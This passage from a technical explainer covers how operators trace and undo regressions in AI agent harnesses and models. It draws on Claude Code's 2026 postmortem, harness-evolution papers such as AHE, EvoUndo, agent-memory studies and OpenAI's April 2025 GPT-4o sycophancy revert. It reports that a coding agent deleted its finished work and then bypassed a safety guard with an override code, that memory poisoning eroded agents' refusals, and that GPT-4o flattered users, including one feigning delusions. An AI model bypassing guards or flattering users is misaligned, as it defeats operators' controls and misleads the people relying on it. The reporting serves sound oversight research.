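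Bisection also assumes that the software changed from good to bad once and stayed bad, which was not true of Claude Code. Suppose an engineer starts on April 19 with the 37 releases and a perfect evaluation that detects all three faults under a Team subscriber's default settings. The middle release, version 2.1.87 from March 29, fails because of the effort setting, the caching bug or both, so the engineer discards all the later releases. Every remaining test fails too, and after six tests the search ends at version 2.1.68, which lowered the default effort on March 4. That answer is correct for March, but Anthropic restored the Team default on April 7. The fault affecting the subscriber on April 19 is the length limit, which was introduced in the half of the releases that the engineer discarded after the first test.

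Using a separate test for each symptom avoids this, because the engineer then has only one change from good to bad to find per test. The engineer can explicitly set effort to high in every run to remove one fault from the comparison. A test that resumes an idle session and asks Claude why it made an earlier edit would target the caching bug, and a set of coding tasks in fresh sessions would target the length limit.

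### New controls and gradual rollouts

Anthropic says it will now run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and will keep removing lines to measure their effects. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. It has also told its developers to apply instructions meant for one model only to that model. The length limit was a response to Opus 4.7's verbosity, but it also affected users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Restricting it to Opus 4.7 would have prevented that, but Opus 4.7 would still have lost 3%, so testing each model separately matters too.

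More Anthropic employees will use the exact public build, and the code review tool will be able to read more repositories. Anthropic also plans a broader set of evaluations, a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that could make Claude less capable.

A gradual rollout can help identify which change caused a problem, as well as limit the damage. If the operator gives a change to a random group of users and keeps the rest on the old version, both groups use the product on the same days and are equally exposed to the operator's other changes. A lasting difference between them then points to the new change. Suppose 1% of sessions normally draw a complaint and a bad edit raises this to 1.3%. By the formula used earlier, the operator needs about 19,800 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot for an internal test but much easier to collect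 from a widely used product.

The groups have to be random, and the operator has to record who received what. Anthropic's changes in March and April also reached different users at different times, but this made the search harder. For example, the changes to default effort followed subscription plans, and people on different plans may use Claude Code differently. If several edits go out in the same week, assigning each one independently lets the operator measure their effects separately. The factorial design discussed later for prompts and models uses the same idea.

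These controls help Anthropic's engineers more than its customers. The release notes never mentioned the length limit, so customers could not have looked it up. InfoQ quotes a Hacker News commenter who found it deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one. Anthropic created an account on X to explain its product decisions but did not promise to publish every prompt edit. Reddit users also pointed out that Claude Code sometimes gives subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, which is visible only in detailed logs and is not discussed in the postmortem.

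### The serving faults of 2025

When users say that a model has become worse, the cause is often in the surrounding software or infrastructure, as The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* observes. In 2026 Anthropic could quickly confirm that its API and serving software were working normally, which narrowed the search to the harness. In August and September 2025, by contrast, the prompts and weights had not changed, and the faults were in the systems that ran the model.

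Searching Claude Code's releases or its prompt would not have found the cause of the 2025 faults. About 30% of Claude Code users who made requests during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic said its routing was "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server. Two developers with identical software could therefore get consistently different results. The fault in choosing tokens was even less predictable. It could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it, or whether debugging tools were on.

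To isolate that fault, the engineers wrote a small program that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on Google's TPU chips. Since the code was the same on both, this suggested that the fault was in the software that translated it for the TPUs. Privacy rules had slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, when Anthropic changed how it distributed requests, but the company did not immediately connect the two.

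Anthropic rolled back the setting that had put stray characters into answers, and added tests for such characters to its deployment process. It corrected the routing rules on September 4, but the fix did not reach every cloud platform until September 18. For the token fault, it also replaced the fast approximate calculation with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient. The exact version can include or exclude slightly different tokens near the cutoff for unlikely words, which could change how a customer's application behaves, so Anthropic warned that some users might need to adjust that cutoff.

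In 2025 Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first, but its checks still missed that year's faults. A gradual rollout can reveal a regression only if someone measures something that the regression changes. Afterward Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its production systems. About six months later, its evaluations at first failed to reproduce the Claude Code problems. Even a continuous check that sends fresh prompts to the production API cannot detect a bug that appears only after a Claude Code session has been idle for an hour.

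## Agentic Harness Engineering: every edit committed with a prediction and reverted if it fails

Anthropic had to work out after the fact what each of its Claude Code edits had done. An engineer who writes down an edit's expected effects before making it can check them against the results. Lin, Liu and colleagues automated this approach in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026). In their system, AHE, released in April of that year, one AI agent edits the harness of another and predicts which tasks each edit will fix or break. The system then compares the predictions with the next round of results and reverts edits that failed. The model's weights stay the same.

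### One round of the loop

AHE stores the harness as files of seven types:

- the system prompt
- tool descriptions, which tell the model how to use each tool
- tool implementations, the code that runs when the model calls a tool
- middleware, code that runs between the agent's steps and can, for example, add a warning after a risky command
- skills, written workflows that the agent loads when they are relevant
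- configurations for sub-agents, which take over part of a task
- long-term memory, a file of lessons from earlier tasks

The starting harness has only a short system prompt and a tool for running shell commands. Lin and colleagues kept it small so that they could tell how much of the performance came from the loop rather than from a harness already suited to the tasks.

Each round has five steps:

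1. The coding agent attempts every task twice.
2. The system compares the new results with those of the previous round and checks them against the predictions for each recent edit.
3. It rolls back the edits that this check rejects.
4. A debugging agent reads the records of all attempts and writes a report on each task, with an overview.
5. An editing agent, called the Evolve Agent, uses these reports to make new edits. It saves each one as a separate Git commit and describes it in a change manifest.

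In the manifest, the Evolve Agent lists the files it changed, the failure it is trying to fix, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break. It also explains why it chose, say, middleware rather than the system prompt. It is not allowed to change the tests, the logs or the model's settings, so it cannot raise the score by weakening a test or making the model reason more.

AHE rolls back whole files, which works well as long as each edit is in a separate file. But four of the eight edits that Lin and colleagues describe in detail changed the shell tool's code. One added a guard to block commands that would delete finished work, and two of the others later extended it. Restoring the file to its state before the guard would remove all three edits. Restoring files is otherwise enough in AHE because every attempt runs in a fresh sandbox. In an agent that keeps running, an edit can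 leave behind data that a revert does not remove.

The loop also never tests a rollback in isolation. After reverting an edit, the Evolve Agent immediately adds new ones, and the next round measures the combined result. If the score recovers, either the rollback or the new edits could be responsible.

### The rise from 69.7% to 77.0%

Lin and colleagues ran the loop once, for ten rounds and about 32 hours, using GPT-5.4 for every agent. The loop used the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work such as recovering a damaged database or setting up a web server. The starting harness succeeded in 69.7% of attempts, and the best evolved harness in 77.0%. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 71.9%.

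With two attempts per task, this is a rise from 124 to 137 successes in 178 attempts. Some of the 13 extra successes may be luck, because Lin and colleagues chose the best harness by its score on the same tasks that had guided the edits, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate true performance. By the earlier formula, detecting a 7.3-point gain with 80% power takes about 140 tasks if each version attempts every task once and 10% of outcomes flip. A second attempt at each task reduces this number.

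The researchers also tested the final harness on SWE-bench Verified, whose problems were not used to make the edits. It solved 75.6% of them, compared with 75.2% for the starting harness, and used 12% fewer tokens. Results got worse on three of the smaller code repositories. On scikit-learn, one of the three, the success rate fell from 93.8% to 87.5%, a difference of two problems out of 32. These drops could be side effects of the edits, but differences this small could also be chance. The harness also helped several other models, although changing the model makes it necessary to separate the harness's effect from the model's.

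### How accurate the predictions were

Lin and colleagues scored the predictions by precision and recall. For fixes, precision is the share of predicted fixes that happened, and recall is the share of actual fixes that the Evolve Agent had predicted. The table compares the averages over nine rounds with the results of random guessing.

| Prediction | Precision | Random precision | Recall | Random recall |
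|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Regressions | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The Evolve Agent was about five times as accurate as chance at predicting fixes, but only about twice as accurate as chance at predicting regressions. Over the nine rounds, five of its 43 regression predictions came true, and it missed 40 other regressions. Random guessing would typically have got two or three right, and would have got five or more about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the agent could predict regressions at all.

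The result for fixes looks much stronger, but the comparison with chance exaggerates it. The random guesses appear to cover all 89 tasks, including those that had already passed both attempts and had nothing to fix, whereas the Evolve Agent knew which tasks had failed. Suppose it makes an edit that does nothing and predicts that eight tasks will be fixed. The coding agent solves each of these tasks half the time and solved each once in the last two attempts. Each has a 25% chance of passing both attempts in the next round, so on average two of the eight will look fixed, and the useless edit will have a precision of 25%. The chance that at least one looks fixed is about 90%, so a rule that kept any edit with at least one confirmed fix would usually keep this one.

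Chance also makes regressions harder to predict. If a task passes twice and then fails once for reasons unrelated to any edit, nobody could have predicted the failure from the edit. A null test, which runs the same harness in both rounds, would show how often this happens and give a fairer baseline for both kinds of prediction.

### Several edits in one round

AHE's comparison of two rounds is weaker evidence than an ablation, because the Evolve Agent often makes several edits between rounds and any of them could have changed the score. The predictions help identify the cause only if they name different tasks for different edits and turn out to be right. The manifest does not link the 40 regressions that the Evolve Agent failed to predict to any edit.

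A task called path-tracing shows the problem. In round 4, the coding agent produced and checked a correct image, then deleted it while tidying up, so it failed both attempts. The Evolve Agent responded with two edits. One added rules to the system prompt and the shell tool's description, including a rule to leave finished work alone. The other added the guard to the shell tool. Their manifest entries listed the same four predicted fixes, including path-tracing, and the coding agent then passed that task on both attempts. The check against the predictions therefore supports both edits equally.

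The records of the attempts show more than the manifest does. In both successful attempts, the coding agent tried to delete the image despite the new rule, and the guard blocked the command. This is good evidence that the guard was necessary, but we would need a run with the guard alone to know whether it would have been enough without the new rules.

Predictions can also miss real improvements. In the first round, the Evolve Agent added 68 lines of general advice to the system prompt and predicted 14 fixes. A database-recovery task was not among them, but it went from passing one of two attempts to passing both, and then passed every attempt in the remaining rounds. That many successes in a row are unlikely to be luck. The advice to reread the task and repeat the official checks matches what the coding agent did differently, though the same round also changed how the shell tool handles long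 commands.

When an edit's prediction fails, AHE sometimes repairs a useful but incomplete edit instead of reverting it. By round 7 the score had dropped from 75.8% to 73.0%, and a web-server task that the guard should have fixed failed both attempts. The coding agent had bypassed the guard by adding an override code to its delete commands. The Evolve Agent kept the guard but stopped the override from working for finished files. In round 8, both attempts at the task succeeded and the overall score peaked at 77.0%.

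### What the component swaps say about a revert

To find out where the improvement came from, Lin and colleagues took one component at a time from the evolved harness and put it into the starting harness. The table converts their percentages into successful attempts. The last row adds the four separate changes to the starting score.

| Harness | Easy (of 8) | Medium (of 110) | Hard (of 60) | All (of 178) | Success rate |
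|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 7 | 86 | 31 | 124 | 69.7% |
| With evolved memory | 4 | 92 | 38 | 134 | 75.3% |
| With evolved tools | 6 | 96 | 28 | 130 | 73.0% |
| With evolved middleware | 8 | 90 | 30 | 128 | 71.9% |
| With evolved system prompt | 6 | 86 | 28 | 120 | 67.4% |
| Full evolved harness | 8 | 97 | 32 | 137 | 77.0% |
| Sum of separate effects | 3 | 106 | 31 | 140 | 78.7% |

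Memory, tools and middleware gained 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points, a total of 11.1, but the full harness gained only 7.3. The evolved system prompt alone lost 2.3 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that the components interact. They suggest that memory, middleware and the prompt all push the agent to check its work again, so together they waste steps on long tasks.

The overall totals are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the 11.1 points leave out the prompt's loss. With that loss included, summing the separate effects predicts 140 successes, three more than the full harness achieved. On hard tasks, where memory alone beat the full harness by 38 to 32, the sum is off by one. Tools, middleware and the prompt each lowered the hard score when added alone, which is enough to explain why the full harness did worse than memory alone. Medium tasks show the clearest sign of an interaction,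 with nine fewer successes for the full harness than the sum predicts. Overlap could also explain this, since two components that fix the same task can fix it only once.

When two edits fix some of the same tasks, an engineer who uses one edit's original gain to predict the effect of reverting it will overestimate the loss. Suppose edit A alone fixes tasks 1 to 10 and edit B alone fixes tasks 6 to 15, so together they fix 15 tasks. Removing A from the combined harness loses five tasks instead of ten, because B still fixes tasks 6 to 10.

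The opposite can happen when one edit depends on another. According to Lin and colleagues, the agent can follow the evolved prompt's 79 lines of advice only with help from the other components. Adding the prompt to the starting harness lowered the score by 2.3 points, but removing it from the full harness might lower the score too. The researchers reported only additions to the starting harness. Removing each component from the full harness in turn would have taken four more test runs.

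Each of these swaps also includes many edits. The evolved memory contains 12 lessons, and the shell tool grew to 1,364 lines. A useful component may still contain a harmful edit, and finding it would require ablations within the component.

### Testing edits before keeping them

AHE puts edits into the harness first and judges them afterward. Three related systems test them earlier, and each keeps a similar record.

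*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an ablation. Its agent proposes several edits at once, each with a record of the failure it targets, the part of the harness it changes, its expected effect and its risks. The system tests each edit separately against the same parent harness, on two sets of tasks. It accepts an edit if the success rate falls on neither set and rises on at least one.

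The system then merges all the accepted edits. In the published algorithm, the merged harness becomes the new starting point without having to pass the same test, so two overlapping or conflicting edits could both get through. On Terminal-Bench 2, MiniMax M2.5 improved from 40.5% to 61.9% on the tasks whose records the agent never saw. But the scores on those tasks helped decide which edits to keep, so this is not an independent test of the final harness.

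In *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026), the manifest lists the changed components, the intended effect and the tasks likely to improve or regress. A Critic agent compares these claims with the records of earlier attempts and can ask for one revision. A program then rejects any edit that makes the agent fail a task it had solved. This catches regressions not listed in the manifest, whereas AHE would already have committed the edit.

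Because of random failures, such a strict rule rejects many harmless edits. If the agent has solved 60 tasks and would solve each of them again 98% of the time, a harmless edit has only about a 30% chance of passing. *HarnessX* also has a mode for edits that help some tasks and harm others. In this mode, the system can create a second version of the harness and send each task to the version that has worked better on similar tasks. This limits side effects, but the operator must then maintain several harnesses and record which one handled each task.

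*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds two fields to AHE's manifest. One identifies which of the coding agent's complaints about the harness led to an edit, and the other gives a confidence score for those complaints. In each round, the system builds one version of the harness that changes only code (tools, middleware and sub-agents) and another that changes only written guidance (prompts, tool descriptions, skills and memory). It tests both, starts from the better one and adds useful edits from the other. A second manifest records which edits it kept, dropped or removed as duplicates, and why.

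This separates the effect of the code edits from that of the guidance edits, but not the effects of individual edits within each group. The acceptance rule also has a gap, because the system accepts the merged harness if the better of the two versions beat the old harness, and that version's score was not measured on the merged harness.

HarnessCompass also bans edits that mention specific tasks or tests. The researchers let both systems learn from 50 problems in SWE-bench Verified, then tested the results on the other 450, using GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning.

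| Harness | Rounds | 50 problems used for editing | 450 other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 0 | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE | 20 | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass | 5 | 66.0% | 60.4% |

AHE gained 9.0 points on the problems it had learned from but only 3.1 on the others, so many of its edits may have fixed particular problems without improving the agent in general. The results for HarnessCompass come from its own developers, but with 450 problems, this is a larger test of new tasks than most in this area.

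### Comparison with simpler methods

A loop that attempts the same tasks many times has many chances to succeed, even if its edits do little. In a July 2026 critique, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared AHE with methods that spend a similar budget on the tasks themselves. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, and gave every method five attempts per task or five rounds. The table shows averages over the three models. The middle column gives results without access to the benchmark's tests. In the last column, the methods could use the tests, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

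| Method | Without tests | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Starting harness, five successive revisions | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| AHE | 67.4% | 79.0% |

Without the tests, a single attempt with the starting harness scored 68.2%, slightly more than AHE. Letting the model try five times and choose its best answer worked better.

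For an operator who wants a harness for future work, the success rate of a single attempt matters more than the comparison with tests, because new tasks seldom come with a test that identifies the right answer. On average, that rate rose from 67.6% with the starting harness to 69.7% with AHE, and for GPT-5.4 it rose from 75.9% to 78.6%. These gains are much smaller than the 7.3 points that Lin and colleagues reported, but the conditions differed. Wang and colleagues ran half as many rounds, with one attempt per task instead of two, which gave the Evolve Agent less evidence. They also switched off an agent that searches the web for ideas from other coding agents, to measure only what the loop learned from its own results.

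They then let AHE learn from 45 tasks, used ten more to choose the best harness and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score across the three models was 63.2% both before and after AHE's edits. If the edits do not help with new tasks, many of the fixes credited to them were either luck or specific to the 45 training tasks. But 34 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate improvement. A gain like AHE's 3.1 points on the 450 other problems in the HarnessCompass study would be hard to detect.

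Editing the harness helped much more in long games, where the agent has to discover the rules as it plays. Wang and colleagues tested this on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, using Claude Opus 4.8 and a harness already designed for such games. With a fixed harness, the agent averaged 43.3 points out of 100. The average rose to 59.3 when the agent could edit its memory during play, and to 77.5 when it could also edit its skills, tools and other code. The agent adapted the harness to each game separately, so these results don't show whether the same edits would help in a new game.

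## EvoUndo: agent edits that a plain revert does not undo

Unlike AHE, which starts every attempt in a fresh sandbox, many deployed agents keep running and carry settings, files and memory from one task to the next. If an edit adds code that saves a file of shortcuts, reverting that code does not delete the file. The agent keeps using the shortcuts if the old code also reads the file.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies edits that agents make to their own harness while it is running. An edit may overwrite a setting, reorder middleware, write a file, open a network connection or register a listener (code that runs when a certain event occurs). Git tracks none of these changes unless someone commits them, so reverting a commit can leave them in place.

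### Recording the old value first

In the simplest example, an agent changes a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. The settings then contain only the new value, so an operator can restore the old one only if it was recorded before the edit. EvoUndo saves the old value before making the edit and records whether the setting existed. If it didn't, undoing the edit means deleting the setting.

Each edit comes with three further parts:

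- a capture step, which records the earlier state that the undo will need
- a recovery program, which uses this record to reverse the edit
- a declared scope, which lists the parts of the harness that the edit affects

The recovered state is

ŝ = u(m(s), w(s), r)

where s is the state before the edit, m is the edit, w is the capture step and u is the recovery program. The last term, r, is a receipt for anything the edit created. If an edit opens a network connection, for example, the capture step cannot record that connection in advance, so the recovery program needs the receipt to close it.

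Undoing some edits takes more than restoring an old value. If an agent inserts a rate limiter at the front of the middleware, the capture step has to record the order of the existing items. If an edit touches several parts of the harness, its changes may also have to be undone in reverse order.

A model could make the test easier by leaving an affected part out of the declared scope. To prevent this, EvoUndo compares the harness before and after the edit, checks the record of what the edit did, and rejects any edit with an undeclared effect. In a test, it flagged all 300 deliberately incomplete scopes and none of the 300 complete ones.

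A recovery program that always sets the timeout to 30 would pass a test on the original harness, where the timeout was 30, but fail if it had been 45. EvoUndo therefore applies and reverses each edit in many altered states of the harness, with extreme timeouts, missing tools or unfamiliar middleware. The recovery program must succeed in all ten states used for feedback, in at least 19 of 20 further states that resemble those ten, and in at least 19 of 20 with a different structure.

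### 197 useful edits that failed the recovery test

Sah and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, write one edit for each of 600 tasks. Of these, 478 did what the task required, but 197 of those failed the recovery test. The last two columns of the table show how many of the failures a reference solver could fix with a basic or an extended set of recovery operations.

| Part of the harness edited | Passed both tests | Did not do the task | Did the task, failed recovery | Solver, basic | Solver, extended |
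|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools | 38 | 15 | 47 | 45 | 45 |
| Middleware | 1 | 24 | 75 | 0 | 72 |
| Listeners | 91 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Files and connections | 26 | 39 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Several parts | 29 | 40 | 31 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 281 | 122 | 197 | 48 | 191 |

No edit to the settings failed recovery, so the timeout example illustrates the idea rather than a common failure. Middleware was the hardest part to recover, with 75 failures and one pass.

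The researchers then kept each edit fixed and gave the model up to four attempts to rewrite the capture step, recovery program and scope. They tried four kinds of feedback from the failed test, and none led to a repair for any of the 197 edits. Independently generated attempts repaired six. Each kind of feedback had earlier led to repairs for 101 to 117 of 120 edits with deliberately planted faults.

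The reference solver, which uses fixed rules rather than a language model and has access to information the model lacks, helps explain the difference. With the basic recovery language, which can restore only settings, prompts, tools and the rules for routing requests, the solver could recover 48 of the 197 edits. With the extended language, it could recover 191. That language adds operations for middleware order, listeners, files and connections, and for combining several of these in sequence. So in most cases the model failed because the basic language lacked the operations it needed, but it also failed on the 48 edits that the basic language could undo.

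### Better feedback or a better language

To separate these two problems, Sah and colleagues varied the feedback and the recovery language independently. General feedback listed the affected parts of the harness and the success rates. Detailed feedback also listed the exact differences left after recovery and the order of the edit's changes. They later repeated the experiment on 96 of the edits with a second model, Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows how many edits each model repaired.

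| Feedback | Recovery language | gpt-oss-120b, all 197 | gpt-oss-120b, 96 edits | Qwen3.8-27B, same 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Basic | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Detailed | Basic | 38 | 38 | 26 |
| General | Extended | 180 | 85 | 53 |
| Detailed | Extended | 167 | 80 | 64 |

The extended language made the larger difference for both models. It helped even with the 48 edits that the solver could recover in the basic language. With general feedback, gpt-oss-120b repaired none of these 48 in the basic language and 38 in the extended one.

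Separately, the two improvements repaired 38 and 180 edits, which would total 218, but together they repaired only 167. That is an interaction effect of −51 edits, or −26 percentage points. At least 21 of those 51 were unavoidable, because there were only 197 edits to repair. The rest reflects imperfect repair, including a real drop when gpt-oss-120b received detailed feedback in the extended language. Qwen did better with detailed feedback in both languages, but its answers also had to follow a constrained format, so the comparison doesn't show why the models differed.

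### Saving only what the edit touched

A much simpler method did better than EvoUndo. Sah and colleagues made a second, legitimate change after each of 300 new edits, then tried to undo only the original edit. They compared EvoUndo with restoring a snapshot of the whole harness and with restoring saved copies of only the values the edit had affected.

| Method | Second change in a different part | Second change in the same part |
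|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole harness | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the affected values | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring the whole harness always failed because it erased the second change too. Returning to an old model checkpoint has the same drawback. Restoring only the affected values always worked when the second change was elsewhere, and EvoUndo never succeeded where this method failed. An operator who can save the old values therefore has little reason to ask a model for a recovery program. Sah and colleagues intend EvoUndo for cases where direct restoration isn't possible, but they did not show that it works better there.

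Changes to the same part are harder to separate. Suppose the middleware list contains only a logger. One edit puts a rate limiter in front of it, and a later edit adds a cache at the end. Restoring the list saved before the first edit removes both the rate limiter and the cache. Undoing only the first edit means removing the rate limiter and keeping the logger and cache, much as a Git revert removes particular lines.

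The evidence for EvoUndo comes from a preprint by four independent researchers, who tested it on a synthetic harness with two models. Their tests did not cover outside services or programs that the harness doesn't manage. In the main experiment, the model was given summary scores from states that were meant to be hidden while it repaired edits, though a stricter follow-up withheld those scores. Of the recovery programs that passed a test on only two states, 17% failed on a larger hidden set. None of the programs that passed a test on 20 states failed on the hidden set, but that test also rejected 47 programs that would have met the hidden standard. The test compares stored state rather than the agent's answers, so it shows only indirectly whether the harness's earlier behavior was restored.

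### Memory that outlasts a revert

An agent's memory can also preserve a behavior after a revert. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), the coding agents Cline and Gemini CLI write instructions for themselves and load them into the system prompt in later sessions. Restoring an old version of the standard prompt would leave these instructions in place.

Memory can greatly change an agent's behavior without any change to the model. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45% after it accumulated memories of earlier tasks, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

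*Is this machine playing?* (2026) used an ablation to trace one skill to specific text in an agent's memory. The agents built towers in a simulated world and kept notes for 30 hours. Many discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produced extra blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's notes, it built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on three other goals did not change. The undo was precise as far as the test measured, but the test covered only one agent, with five runs per goal.

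Changing the prompt may do little about a behavior that comes from memory. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) filled agents' memories with a mix of correct and misleading entries. By the third round of questions, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 91.7% of the time. Adding safety guidelines to the system prompt lowered this to 79.0%, and also giving the agent a tool for correcting its memory lowered it to 61.1%. On tasks that involved using tools, the same two changes lowered the rate only from 91.6% to 89.2% and then to 86.7%. Agents without access to the memory were significantly safer.

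Deleting the original entry isn't always enough either, because an agent may have mentioned the same information elsewhere or copied it into summaries. *MemCut* (2026) tested this with 456 facts stored in agents' memories. Deleting the entry that disclosed a fact, along with anything the system had derived from it, still left 85% to 99% of the facts recoverable from what remained. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends undoing an entry together with everything derived from it, which requires the system to record where each summary or rule came from.

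Another problem with restoring an older model is that it inherits notes the newer model wrote. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models, one Llama and one Qwen, take notes on 48 invented histories and then answer questions from each other's notes. One model scored 9.9 percentage points higher with the other's notes than with its own, and the other scored 13.3 points lower. Repairs made to the inherited notes without the original histories never brought the model reading them back to 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. Repairs that used the histories reached that level in 34 of 48 cases in one direction of transfer. An operator who may want to restore an older model should therefore keep the raw history as well as the notes.

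None of these studies reverted a prompt or model while keeping the memory accumulated while it was in use, so the evidence that memory would preserve a behavior is indirect. A direct test would run the reverted agent twice, once with its current memory and once with a copy saved before the edit. Any difference beyond ordinary variation between runs would come from the memory.

### Runtimes that record effects

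Some newer agent runtimes, the software that executes an agent's steps, record effects as they happen. *Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) divides these effects into three classes. On its own, the runtime can roll back reversible effects, such as file writes. For compensable effects, such as database writes, it runs a reversal procedure the developer supplied. It can only log irreversible effects, such as sent emails. Shepherd restores the agent and its environment together, and in tests on three software environments a rollback took about 0.14 to 0.15 seconds.

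*Planarian* (2026) describes a runtime that restores files and remote databases but leaves the agent's context unchanged, so the agent remembers its failed attempts. This helps it avoid repeating mistakes, but it also means that restoring the environment won't remove a behavior the agent learned during those attempts.

Another approach is to have each component undo its own side effects. In DeepSeek Harness, an open-source harness released as a developer preview, every capability is a plugin. Its design follows *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (2026), whose goal is to revert all of a component's side effects when someone removes it. If this works, developers could roll back changes one plugin at a time.

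Existing undo features can have large gaps. Claude Code lets developers rewind a session, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that rewinding doesn't restore files changed by shell commands. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with persistent state and found more research on storing and retrieving state than on recovering from mistakes in it.

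### Actions that have left the system

A rollback cannot unsend an email. The runtime in *L3M* (2026) keeps a journal for restoring files, but it can only limit web requests in advance. *Cordon* (2026) holds outward-facing actions in an outbox until it has checked the agent's whole sequence of steps. The operator can cancel an action in the outbox without reversing anything. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes requiring explicit authorization for actions that nobody can reverse or compensate for.

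To apply such rules, a runtime must distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers attach descriptive flags to a tool. But *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that these flags do not directly identify the action that would reverse a call to that tool.

Rolling back an agent can cause new harm if the outside world has changed since the restored state was saved. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends documents to a list of employees. If someone leaves the company and the operator then restores an older state, the list may include that person again, and the agent could send them confidential documents. To prevent this, the operator would have to check the restored list against the company's current records before letting the agent continue.

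## GPT-4o, April 2025: a prompt patch followed by a checkpoint revert

This is the first case so far in which the model's weights changed. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new checkpoint of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and found that it was badly *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them too much. Within three days, the company tried to fix this by rewriting the system prompt and then by going back to the previous checkpoint.

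### Two fixes in three days

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a more worrying case, in which ChatGPT praised the clear thinking and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions.

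OpenAI watched the feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and began reverting to the previous model on Monday, April 28. Free users got the old model back overnight and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

| | Prompt patch | Return to the previous model |
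|---|---|---|
| Started | Late on April 27 | April 28 |
| Time to complete | Not published | About 24 hours |
| What OpenAI replaced | A few sentences | The whole checkpoint |
| Effect on sycophancy | Reduced "much of the negative impact", according to OpenAI | Back to the level of the late-March model |
| The update's improvements | Kept | Lost |

OpenAI could edit the system prompt while the same model kept running. To change the model, an operator has to load different weights on every machine that serves it, without interrupting users. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI said the revert took around 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

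The patch therefore gave some users relief up to two days before they got the old model back. But the longest delay was the period of about two days when users had the new model and OpenAI had not yet changed anything, so noticing the fault sooner would have helped them at least as much as a faster revert.

OpenAI published no measurements of how sycophantic the model was before and after the patch. Its decision to revert doesn't show that the patch had failed. The patch was a stopgap from the beginning, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company had already decided on the revert by Sunday.

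### How OpenAI built the update

OpenAI updates GPT-4o by fine-tuning a base model and then applying reinforcement learning, which uses several reward signals to rate the model's answers. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

OpenAI's teams test many small adjustments to this process separately, then combine them in a single model. For the April update, the adjustments included better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the adjustments together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

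An invented example shows how several adjustments can each look harmless and still cause trouble together. Suppose the model can answer a question about a weak business plan candidly or with flattery. The primary signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while a measure of user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is

R = primary score + w × approval score

where w is the weight on approval. Suppose also that w starts at zero and each of three adjustments raises it by 0.2.

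| Adjustments included | w | Reward for candid answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Any two | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| All three | 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.14 |

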